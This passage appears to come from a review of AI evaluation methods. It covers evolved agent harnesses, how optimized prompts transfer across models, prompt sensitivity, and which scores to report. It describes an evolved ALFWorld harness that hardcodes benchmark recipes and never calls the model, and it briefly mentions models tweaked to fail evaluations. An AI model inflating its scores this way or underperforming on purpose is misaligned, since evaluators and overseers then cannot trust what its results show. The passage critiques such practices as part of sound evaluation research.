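The most extreme case was an ALFWorld harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. ALFWorld describes a house in text and sets tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness's version of the harness solved all 50 search games, up from none with the original. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and the new version never called the model.

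The program matches the task description against fixed templates. It then looks up where each of 47 objects is likely to be and follows a fixed procedure: heat things in the microwave, cool them in the fridge, and wash them in the sink. It solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which included three task types that never appeared in the search set, one of which was cooling. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer, Opus 4.8, had already learned the benchmark in training.

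The held-out gain is real in this case, since the program solves new games. But the program would get the same score with any model, or with none, so the gain isn't evidence about Qwen3.5-0.8B. If the result shows any model's ability, it shows that of Opus 4.8, which wrote the program. Reporting 93.3% as the small model's latent ability would be wrong, even with a clean test set and no selection bias.

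Most cases are less clear-cut. The evolved ALFWorld harnesses for some larger models still called the model but supplied many of the same recipes. Whether that counts as overfitting depends partly on what the harness is for. Knowing that food is often on a countertop would help in a real kitchen, but knowing the simulator's exact wording for a task would not.

A company that wants a working product may not care whether the ability comes from the model or the harness. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, searched for harnesses that would let small models do routine office work. In one task, an agent had to bring departments' equipment requests within budget. A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 75.0% with a general harness and 98.3% with an evolved one. The latter score was slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97.3% with the general harness, at 8% of the cost.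 The evolved harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice. The result shows that the combined system can do the job, but not that the small model could have made the plan.

It also matters which model wrote the code. In Self-Harness and the ARC-AGI-3 games, the target model wrote the changes itself, so the gain is evidence about its own abilities. When a stronger model writes the harness, the gain may partly reflect the stronger model's abilities, as it may with demonstrations from a stronger teacher.

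A simple control is to keep the evolved harness and replace the target with a much weaker model. If the score barely changes, most of it comes from the code rather than the model. Counting the model calls per task is even easier and would have immediately revealed the problem with the ALFWorld program.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting point, because hand-built harnesses already differ widely in performance. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three such harnesses on questions that require web browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a harness that alternated between reasoning and acting, and 84% with one that used separate roles to plan, act and review the work.

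That 28-point difference excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software. Counting those attempts as failures halves the difference to 14 points. The simpler harness also had different web tools, so the way the agent organized its work doesn't explain the whole difference. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart on the same questions.

Hand-built harnesses for Opus 4.6 score between 58.0% and 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, according to the leaderboard figures that Lee and colleagues cite. Meta-Harness scores 76.4%, about 18 points above the lowest of these and 5 points below the highest, so the size of its gain depends on the baseline, as it does with prompts.

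Self-Harness and Wang and colleagues probably got conflicting results partly because their models started with different success rates. Both studies began with simple harnesses on Terminal-Bench but used different models. The models in Self-Harness initially solved 24–43% of the held-out tasks and often failed for basic reasons, such as never creating the required file. Wang and colleagues' models solved 54–72% of theirs and may have made fewer such mistakes. The rest of the difference could come from the protocol, because only Self-Harness used the held-out tasks to choose its edits.

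Gains also depend on the kind of task. A harness can store a procedure once and reuse it, which helps when tasks follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found significant gains in 16 of 21 combinations of office task and small model. When they varied how much the instances of a task differed, accuracy was 21.1 points higher in the least varied setting than in the most varied. AppWorld's apps also stay the same from task to task. Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common beyond the command line, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic command-line tool is enough for most of the tasks current models can solve.

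Newer studies have started to build these lessons into the search. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so an edit that exploits a quirk of one is less likely to survive. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses separate sets of items for searching, choosing and testing, and also tests on other datasets. *EMHO* (2026) evolved harnesses for navigation and object-handling agents, and the final harnesses beat the originals on held-out tasks. But in several runs, later rounds kept or raised the search score while the held-out score levelled off or fell, so stopping earlier would have produced a better agent.

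## Do optimized prompts work on other models and tasks?

Unlike a soft prompt, which works only with a particular model's embeddings, a text prompt can be used with any language model. An evaluator could therefore tune a text prompt on one model and reuse it on others. The prompt *transfers* if it still helps on those models.

Transfer results form a matrix. Each row is a *source model*, on which an optimizer tuned a prompt, and each column is a *recipient*, which runs that prompt unchanged. Let $T_{ij}$ be the score of recipient $j$ with the prompt from source $i$, and $b_j$ its score with the original prompt. Then

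$$T_{ij}-b_j \quad\text{and}\quad T_{jj}-T_{ij}$$

are the gain from borrowing the prompt and the cost of not tuning one for the recipient. Both can be large at once, so a borrowed prompt that helps may still leave a model far below its best.

### Chess puzzles across eight models

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* fills in most of such a matrix. The model reads a chess position with a list of legal moves and chooses a move. It solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The researchers ran up to six optimizers on each of eight models, then tested the best prompt found for each model on the other seven, using 559 test puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna was tested only as a recipient, because its best prompt was the original one.

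That left 49 pairs of source and recipient. The recipient's average score rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Much of this imbalance comes from one source, Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. It solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the original prompt, but its optimized prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.2 points (one puzzle) to 3.1 points. In the other 42 pairs, the recipient's score rose in 24 and fell in 16.

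The 3.1-point gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%. The difference is only about seven puzzles, and Jev's prompt was one of six borrowed prompts tested on DeepSeek, so luck may explain some of it. The researchers also picked each source's prompt by its score on the same test puzzles, which could inflate the transferred gains if a prompt happened to suit those puzzles.

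Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Demonstrations made up about 78% of the text in Flash Lite's best prompts, and they can help one model and hurt another. An optimizer that only adds demonstrations raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. With the original prompt, Luna writes about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite about 14. Examples that show only a move may have discouraged Luna from reasoning.

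Jev's prompt may have transferred better to other models because Jev cannot make an illegal move or a formatting mistake. A search on Jev can therefore raise the score only by improving its choice of moves, and better advice about choosing moves could help any model.

The researchers also tested the puzzle prompts in games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Three models played from ten starting positions, three times each, and each game stopped after at most ten moves by the model. The main measure was *regret*, which is how much lower the engine rated the model's move than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn. Average regret fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

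Average regret was a poor measure for the two weaker models. Qwen3.8 27B averaged 7,094 with the original prompt and 7,030 with the optimized one. Averages that high come mostly from moves that miss or allow checkmate, so an improvement in ordinary moves would barely change them. Qwen's median regret fell from 71 to 48. Qwen and DeepSeek together lost by checkmate in 15 of 60 games with the optimized prompts and 23 of 60 with the original ones, though that difference could be luck.

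### Language and vision tasks

Prompts tuned for one model did worse on other models on ANLI, a test in which the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune a prompt for each of 11 models and tried every prompt on the other ten. Accuracy on 400 items fell by an average of 1.4 points. One model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt did not help the first.

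Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models the same ten GEPA prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted a model towards one answer or another on each question. On average, one model's shifts explained only 9% of the variation in another's, although the models' answers agreed much more closely. Two models can therefore give similar answers even when the same rewording affects them on different questions.

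Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, measured both the gain from borrowing and the cost of not tuning. Their optimizer, GRACE, shows the proposer some successes along with the failures and rejects any rewrite that doesn't raise the validation score. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and gave them to GPT-4.1. They also tuned prompts on GPT-4.1 itself. These are GPT-4.1's test scores:

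| Task | Test items | Original prompt | Prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 200 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
| Finding translation errors | 140 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 95 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Recommending films | 140 | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 400 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

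On average, the borrowed prompts raised GPT-4.1's score by 5.9 points and the prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 raised it by 19.5, so about 30% of the possible gain transferred. On the beliefs task, the borrowed prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score. Llama 3.3 70B gained 7.2 points from the same borrowed prompts. The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, because Shi and colleagues tested several finalists and reported the best test score.

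In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) found that different parts of a prompt can transfer differently. The task was to sort messages from a busy chat room into separate conversations. For each of four ways of posing the task, they used a version of GEPA to tune the task instructions, the layout of the chat log, or both for Qwen3.5-9B. They then moved the tuned prompts to Gemma-4-12B.

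The tuned instructions helped Gemma in three of the four setups. In the fourth, the search had found no instruction better than the original, so there was nothing to transfer. Tuned layouts had helped Qwen in all four setups, but in most of them Gemma did worse with the tuned layout than with the original prompt. Takada and colleagues ran each search once, so another search might have found a layout that suited both models.

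The most favorable results come from questions about images. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the proposer see the images on which the target model had failed. The resulting prompts were mostly checklists, with steps such as reading a chart's axes, units and legend before comparing values. They then ran the prompts optimized for three other models, unchanged, on Qwen3.5-4B. Across eight benchmarks, these prompts averaged 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the 70.3% scored by a TextGrad prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself.

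DSPy was a stronger baseline than TextGrad. Its prompts for Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72.0%, within the borrowed prompts' range of 71.5% to 73.1%. The proposer for the borrowed prompts also had access to the failed images, while TextGrad's did not. Tuning a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B itself still helped, since the checklist prompt made for it scored 75.0%. The comparison also doesn't show how much the borrowed prompts improved on a plain prompt.

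### What makes a prompt portable?

Whether a prompt works on other models seems to depend mostly on its content. Advice about the task can help any model that doesn't already follow it, but a fix for one model's tendencies may not help a model with different ones. A checklist for reading charts is mostly advice about the task, whereas demonstrations that improve Flash Lite's chess, or a layout that helps Qwen keep track of a chat, may depend more on how those models process text. The coin-flip study, in which the same six methods gave different results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite, fits this explanation.

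Shi and colleagues found that gains from optimized prompts transferred well on one task and much less on another. The film prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3 raised DeepSeek's score by 18.6 points, Llama's by 23.6 and GPT-4.1's by 17.1. A likely reason is that the original prompt left out something about the benchmark's criteria for similar films, information that none of the models had. If so, the shared gain came more from a clearer question than from better reasoning. By contrast, the shapes prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 31.5 points but Llama's by only 3.0 and GPT-4.1's by 9.0. On that task, the hand-written instruction "Let's think step by step" didn't transfer either, raising DeepSeek's score from 65.5% to 80.0% but lowering GPT-4.1's from 43.0% to 40.0%.

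Prompts may also transfer better from weaker models to stronger ones than the other way around. The chess study cites earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones, while prompts from large models did worse on smaller ones. Jev's prompt fits this pattern, and so do the checklists, whose three source models all scored far below Qwen3.5-4B. One possible reason is that a strong model's prompt can leave out steps that a weaker model needs. But none of these studies varied the strength of the source model while holding the model family, the optimizer and the kind of prompt fixed. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 started within four points of each other, so overall strength on these tasks can't explain their differences in transfer.

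### Harder and shifted versions of a task

A prompt can also fail on the model it was made for if the task changes. An instruction written for puzzles with three objects may be wrong or useless for puzzles with seven. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal this, because its items come from the same source as the items used to optimize the prompt. Evolved harnesses may also fail on unfamiliar tasks.

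Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this *prompt distributional overfitting*. They blame the way optimizers add a rule for each new failure. For a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" applies to every question, but "count tomatoes as vegetables" applies to very few. Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

$$I(p)=\text{length of }p\text{ in tokens}\times\big(1-\bar s(p)\big),$$

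where $\bar s(p)$ is the average relevance of the prompt's rules across possible inputs, from 0 to 1. A 400-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.25 has an inefficiency of 300. A 100-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10.

Nobody can measure relevance exactly, so their method, TextReg, asks a language model to judge it. TextReg changes a TextGrad-style search in three ways:

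1. Before each rewrite, it discards criticisms that concern only a few examples or only style. It keeps a record of earlier corrections, and a criticism that keeps coming back is more likely to count as general.
2. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown much longer or its rules have become narrower. If so, it writes advice to shorten or generalize them.
3. The next rewrite follows this advice, but only where it can do so without losing a correction that the task needs.

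Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of three-object puzzle and with GSM8K. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. The table averages their scores over four small recipient models:

| Test task | Fixed step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
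| Logical deduction, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking swapped objects, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts scored below the step-by-step prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task, compared with two for TextReg's. Each optimized score is an average over four separate searches, so one unlucky search can't explain the difference. Removing any of the three changes lowered the average score on the harder puzzles for all four models.

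None of the four models tested was the one used for tuning, so the losses combine the effects of a new task and a new model, which can't be separated using this table. The comparison between TextGrad and TextReg is still fair because both were tested under the same two changes.

GRACE limits prompt growth in another way. After five rejected rewrites in a row, it has the proposer merge redundant rules and replace specific ones with general ones. Shi and colleagues also traced a ProTeGi search that lacked this step, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its test score rose from 89.3% to 94.6% after the first step, then fell to 91.1% by the sixth as the prompt filled up with special cases. The test had only 56 items, so the drop was two answers.

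A prompt that works on new tasks may not work on new models, so evaluators need to test the two separately. The chat layout that worked best for Qwen3.5-9B also did well on conversations it had not been tuned for. On chats from Slack, a different platform, it raised Qwen's score from 47.3 to 66.9 out of 100. But most of the tuned layouts failed on Gemma.

### When a developer updates the model

Successive versions of a model often share a name and much of their training, so it is tempting to keep the old prompt. Fu and colleagues' results include two such versions, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which ran the same TextGrad prompts. The table shows how many points those prompts gained or lost compared with the step-by-step prompt:

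| Test task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, five objects | −10.5 | +0.1 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | −7.7 | 0.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects, five objects | +10.3 | +10.9 |
| Tracking swapped objects, seven objects | +1.5 | +18.2 |
| SVAMP | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| MultiArith | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On some tasks, the update didn't change how much the prompts helped, but on seven-object tracking, the newer version gained almost 17 points more from them than the older one. A newer model can also benefit less. In Khan's comparison, a strict prompt beat a simple one on GPT-4o but lost to it on GPT-5.

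Two versions of a model can give similar answers with one prompt, yet their answers can change differently when the prompt changes. With the original ANLI prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed more closely than most pairs of models in Chlenski and colleagues' study. But when both switched to the same new prompts, the shifts in one model's answers explained less than 10% of the variation in the other's shifts.

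The simplest way to adapt an old prompt is to use it as the seed for a new search, with the plain prompt as a second seed in case the old one now hurts performance. Takada and colleagues' results suggest keeping the task instructions and searching again for the layout. Demonstrations are also worth retesting, since their effects differed so much between the chess models. An evaluator could also have the proposer cut the old prompt to its general advice before searching, as GRACE does when a search stalls. Shi and colleagues used that step only within a search on one model, so it's unclear whether it would help after an update.

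### Comparing models with a borrowed prompt

If an evaluator tunes a prompt on one model and uses it for all of them, the source model gets an advantage. Shi and colleagues' averages show how large it can be:

| Prompts used | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 77.5 | 74.3 | 3.1 |
| Prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3, used for both | 94.1 | 80.2 | 13.9 |
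| Prompts tuned on each model | 94.1 | 93.8 | 0.3 |

With equal tuning, the two models perform almost equally well on these tasks, but the middle row alone makes DeepSeek-V3 look much better. The borrowed prompts did raise GPT-4.1's score, so checking that they beat the original wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The same error can hide progress over time. Suppose last year's model scored 80% with a prompt tuned for it. This year's model scores 78% with that prompt but would score 90% with its own. Reusing the prompt makes a 10-point improvement look like a 2-point decline. Tuning a prompt on the new model and rerunning the old model with it could instead exaggerate the progress.

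Tuning a separate prompt for each model, as Sadjoli and colleagues recommend, avoids both errors. Testing each winning prompt on the other models takes little extra compute. Five models give 20 pairings of a model with another model's prompt, and testing each pairing on 300 items takes 6,000 rollouts, about as many as one of the larger GEPA searches. If another model's prompt beats a model's own, as Jev's did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the search for that model probably missed a better prompt.

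Once a provider withdraws an older model, evaluators can no longer give it the same prompt tuning as newer models and have only its recorded scores. It therefore helps to have tested every model with the same plain prompt as well as its tuned one.

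## Should an evaluation report the best score or the typical one?

Testing every model with both a plain prompt and a tuned one gives two scores per model, and the models can rank differently under the two prompts. Both scores belong to a wider distribution, because a model's score varies across reasonable prompts. Which part of that distribution to report depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

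### Describing the distribution

Suppose an evaluator runs one model with $n$ reasonable prompts and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $S_{(1)}\le\dots\le S_{(n)}$.

- The *mean* is the score to expect from a prompt picked at random.
- The *quantile* $Q(q)$ is the lowest score that at least a share $q$ of the prompts score at or below. $Q(0.5)$ is the median, $Q(0.05)$ shows how the model does with a poor prompt, and $Q(0.95)$ how it does with a very good one.
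- The *expected best of $k$*, written $E_k$, is the average result of picking $k$ prompts at random and keeping the one that scores highest.

The expected best of $k$ is

$$E_k=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,S_{(j)},$$

where the fraction is the share of all $k$-prompt sets in which $S_{(j)}$ is the highest score.

In an invented example with five prompts, model A scores 58, 60, 61, 62 and 64, and model B scores 48, 55, 60, 67 and 70. Five prompts make ten pairs. For model B, 70 is the higher score in four of those pairs, 67 in three, 60 in two and 55 in one, so $E_2$ is 65.6.

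| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 58 | 48 |
| Mean (same as $E_1$) | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Expected best of 2 | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Expected best of 3 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
| Expected best of 4 | 63.6 | 69.4 |
| Best of all 5 | 64 | 70 |

A is slightly better on average for someone who writes one prompt and uses it, but B is the better choice for someone who tries two prompts and can tell which works better.

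*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan et al., 2019) proposed curves like this for comparing ways of training a model. In one of its tests, a simple statistical classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network when researchers could try fewer than ten training setups, but the neural network did better when they could try more. The paper's formula assumes that the same setup can be drawn twice, which makes the estimate too low on average. For model B, it would give 64.5 for two prompts instead of 65.6. The formula above is the unbiased version from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020).

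Both formulas assume independent draws. That is reasonable for random rewordings, but an optimizer generates later candidates based on earlier ones. An evaluator can instead run several complete searches and treat the final prompt from each as one draw.

The example also treats each score as the prompt's true accuracy. If each score came from 100 questions, its standard error would be almost 5 points. Model A's five scores have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, so its prompts might all be equally good, with the 64 being highest by luck. Model B's scores have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so some of its prompts probably are better than others. The winner's curse still applies to the 70, so finding out how good that prompt is would require testing it on new questions.

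### Scoring models on many prompts

Two 2024 papers argued that benchmarks should stop relying on one prompt per task. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 175 rewordings for each of 25 tasks and tested up to 16 models on them. On a task about rhyming words, two models tied for first place with 74% correct when each used its best prompt, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all the prompts.

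They suggested three measures for different users. The maximum suits a developer building one fixed prompt into a product, and they advised checking that prompt on new samples. The average suits a company presenting a new general-purpose model. For a platform with many uses, they proposed multiplying the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. In the example above, this gives 0.62 for model A and 0.63 for model B.

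Running hundreds of prompts on every question is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the cost with PromptEval, which runs each prompt on a few questions and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that prompt $i$ gets question $j$ right is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the prompt and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the question. PromptEval could estimate the distribution over 100 prompts on MMLU for about the cost of running two prompts in full. Medians needed the least data, and extreme quantiles usually needed more.

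This formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, which doesn't hold for the competition mathematics problems that Gao and colleagues studied. PromptEval also describes only the prompts it starts with, so it can't estimate what an optimizer might find.

Polo and colleagues used 100 prompts to test 15 open models on MMLU. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt was typically around 10 points within a single subject, but much smaller when they averaged over all 57 subjects. No set of prompts was consistently best across models.

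### How the 74.7-point gap arises

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, an average gap of 74.7 points between best-case and worst-case accuracy, though this doesn't mean that one prompt scored that much higher than another.

They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One language model reworded each problem, and another discarded rewordings that changed the right answer, which left about 20 per problem. The best case is the share of problems a model got right under at least one wording, including the original. The worst case is the share it got right under every wording. The 74.7 points are the difference between the two, averaged over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. So on average, a model was right under some wordings and wrong under others for about three-quarters of the problems.

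The gap between the best case and the worst case can be large even when every wording gives the same score. Suppose a test has 100 problems and five wordings, and the model fails a different 20 problems under each wording. Every wording scores 80%, but the score is 100% if each problem is counted under its best wording and 0% if each is counted under its worst.

The same problem affects Thakur and colleagues' comparison with prompt optimizers. On 15 GSM8K problems, a DSPy prompt scored 93.3% and the best case over rewordings was 100%. The best case uses a favorable wording chosen separately for each problem, so there may be no single way of rewording the problems that would score 100%.

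The gap also grows as more rewordings are tried. In an analysis with about 13 rewordings per problem, at least one rewording changed the result for 67.2% of problems. Trying a single random rewording revealed a change in only 30% of those problems, and trying five revealed one in 74%.

The gap calculated from the published rates falls from 75 points to about 60 when a different helper model writes the rewordings, checks them and grades the answers. Thakur and colleagues didn't compare the checker's or grader's decisions with human judgments, so some rewordings may have changed the problem.

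Their results for individual kinds of rewording are closer to a spread between prompts. Rewriting problems in the style of a computer program, one of the most damaging kinds, made 41.2% of right answers wrong and corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. For a model that starts at 59%, the average in the study, those rates imply a drop to about 44%. That 15-point drop is large, but much smaller than 75 points.

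### How much do scores vary between prompts?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that a rigid scorer can create most of the apparent spread in accuracy across prompts. They tested Gemma 2 9B on science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the answer option the model gave the highest probability, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation across templates was half a percentage point.

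Individual answers still changed. Human graders checked 50 of the questions and found seven that were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, so the per-question gap in *The Wording Effect* is little guide to the spread between prompts.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

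| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most models, paraphrasing made little difference and typing errors did more harm. GPT-5 was an exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might be steadier in its normal mode. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though this figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

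The size of the spread therefore depends on which prompts count as reasonable. People make typing errors, so a test of everyday use should include some, but a person trying to get the most out of a model would correct them.

Prompt choice can also reorder a leaderboard. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search and classification, using about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. The smallest model, bge-small, ranked last with the default prompts but first when it had its best prompt on each task and the other models had their worst. Every other model could also reach first place this way.

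That arrangement is an upper limit on manipulation, since it requires one person to choose every model's prompts. More realistically, a developer would tune only its own model's prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that doing this for bge-large moved it from fifth to third. But when they resampled the tasks and prompts to measure the uncertainty, its average rank barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.9. The gain was clearer for bge-small, whose average rank improved from 5.6 to 4.2.

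Part of the explanation is that the three bge models used the default prompt "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on all 11 tasks, even those it didn't suit, such as judging the sentiment of tweets. All six models had at most 0.6 billion parameters and none generates text, so these effects may differ in size for chatbots.

### Who will use the model?

A safety evaluator usually wants an upper estimate, because a determined user will try more than one prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines capability elicitation as finding the score that a model could probably reach with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement here includes fine-tuning and extra computation as well as prompting.

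The paper gives three reasons why elicitation matters. First, someone who steals the model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Second, if someone discovers a better technique after release, the developer may learn too late that the model needed stronger safeguards. The paper cites a study in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Third, active elicitation helps to verify that nobody has tweaked the model to fail evaluations it could pass.

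A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes the same approach. It lists prompt optimization among its methods and matches the effort to the resources of people who might misuse the model. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and asked for more detail about those resources.

That detail determines which score to report. In the example above, model B's expected score is 65.6 if an attacker tries two prompts and 69.4 if the attacker tries four. DeepMind's paper acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point, because some further improvement is always possible. It considers putting in more effort than any likely attacker too conservative and a poor use of effort, but leaves open how much effort is right.

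The right score also depends on whether the attacker can recognize a success. Someone writing an exploit can run it, see that it failed and reword the request, so the relevant measure is the share of tasks solved under any of $k$ wordings, even though this per-problem best case is misleading as a score for a single prompt. Someone following chemical instructions may not be able to check each answer safely, so the held-out score of one good prompt is a better estimate of their chance of success.

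For ordinary use, the best score overstates the performance most people will get. Most people type one request and read the answer, so the mean or median over realistic requests is a better guide, and a low quantile shows how badly the model serves people who write poor prompts. A company that builds a model into a product should instead use the score of the best prompt it can find within its budget, tested on new items, because its engineers choose the instruction once for every user.

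Comparing models with a shared prompt is inexpensive, anyone can repeat the test, and no model gets more tuning effort than another. But the same wording doesn't work equally well for every model, and changing the prompt changed model rankings on HELM. If one model reasons only when prompted to and another always reasons, a prompt that doesn't request reasoning will favor the second. Averaging scores over several shared prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, though all of them could still omit something one model needs to perform well.

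### When each model gets its own prompt

Tuning a prompt for each model avoids that problem, but only if the tuning is fair, because unequal effort can decide the result by itself. If an evaluator tries five prompts on model A and one on model B, A is expected to lead 64 to 60. With five prompts each, B would be expected to lead 70 to 64. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) made the same point about neural networks. Training more versions raises the expected score of the best one, so results from teams that trained different numbers aren't directly comparable.

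An equal budget could mean the same number of rollouts or the same amount of money. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, a call to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with the original prompt cost about a tenth as much as a call to GPT-5.6 Luna or Muse Spark 1.2, so the same money would buy about ten times as many calls. Flash Lite started below both models and overtook them after optimization. Equal rollouts make sense for comparing the models themselves, while equal spending makes sense for a buyer deciding which one to build on.

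The searches should also use the same training, validation and test items, and get the same kind of feedback. Otherwise one model's prompt might benefit from more informative examples or a larger validation set. A single search can succeed by luck, so each model needs several. Comparing the average held-out score of the resulting prompts is fairer than comparing the best score.

Developers who choose their own prompts may gain an advantage without intending to. The leaderboard that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied lets contributors set the prompt for their own model, and most of the published scores were above the median score across the prompts tested. A developer may simply report the score from whichever wording worked best during development.

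The proposer is harder to make neutral. If an OpenAI model writes the prompts for a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, its style might suit OpenAI's model better. There is little direct evidence for this. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the Brittlebench tests, yet they lowered GPT-5's score much more than Claude Opus 4.5's. But GPT-4o wasn't optimizing the prompts to raise scores, so this result doesn't settle the question.

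Letting each model write its own prompts would remove the outside helper, but it would also reward models that are good at writing prompts. That is appropriate when users will have only that model to help them. In other cases, an evaluator could run the searches with two or three proposers from different companies, include all the resulting prompts for every model, and check whether the ranking depends on who wrote them. Thakur and colleagues did something similar with their helper models, and the size of the gap changed, but the order of the models from most to least fragile stayed almost the same.

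### What to publish with an optimized score

An optimized score is hard to interpret without details of how the evaluator got it. The table shows what a report on the earlier chemistry example might include. The scores, splits and rollouts are from that example, and the other figures are invented.

| What to report | Chemistry example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 60% with the seed prompt, 63% with a standard step-by-step prompt | The gain over the better baseline is 5 points, not 8 |
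| Held-out score and uncertainty | 68%, a gain of 8 points over the seed (95% interval from −1 to 17) | The true gain could be zero |
| Search budget | One search, about 40 new instructions, 5,100 rollouts | Another model needs the same budget for a fair comparison |
| Data splits | 100 training, 100 validation and 100 test problems, chosen at random | The search didn't use the test problems |
| Computation per problem | One call each, 300 tokens with the seed and 450 with the new prompt | Some of the gain may come from longer answers |
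| Spread over prompts | Ten rewordings of the seed scored 55–65%, with a median of 60% | The optimized prompt beats all ten, but only narrowly |

The interval assumes that only the new prompt was right on 14 of the 100 test problems and only the seed was right on six. Publishing the result for each problem would let readers check this assumption and compare the prompts directly.

The computation row is easy to leave out. In the chess study, the optimized prompts increased the computation needed for evaluation for every model except Muse Spark 1.2, which was already wordy without them.

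Measuring the spread by running ten rewordings on the 100 test problems takes 1,000 rollouts, about a fifth as many as the search. An evaluator who wants to report the best of the ten scores as the model's score would need to confirm it on new problems.
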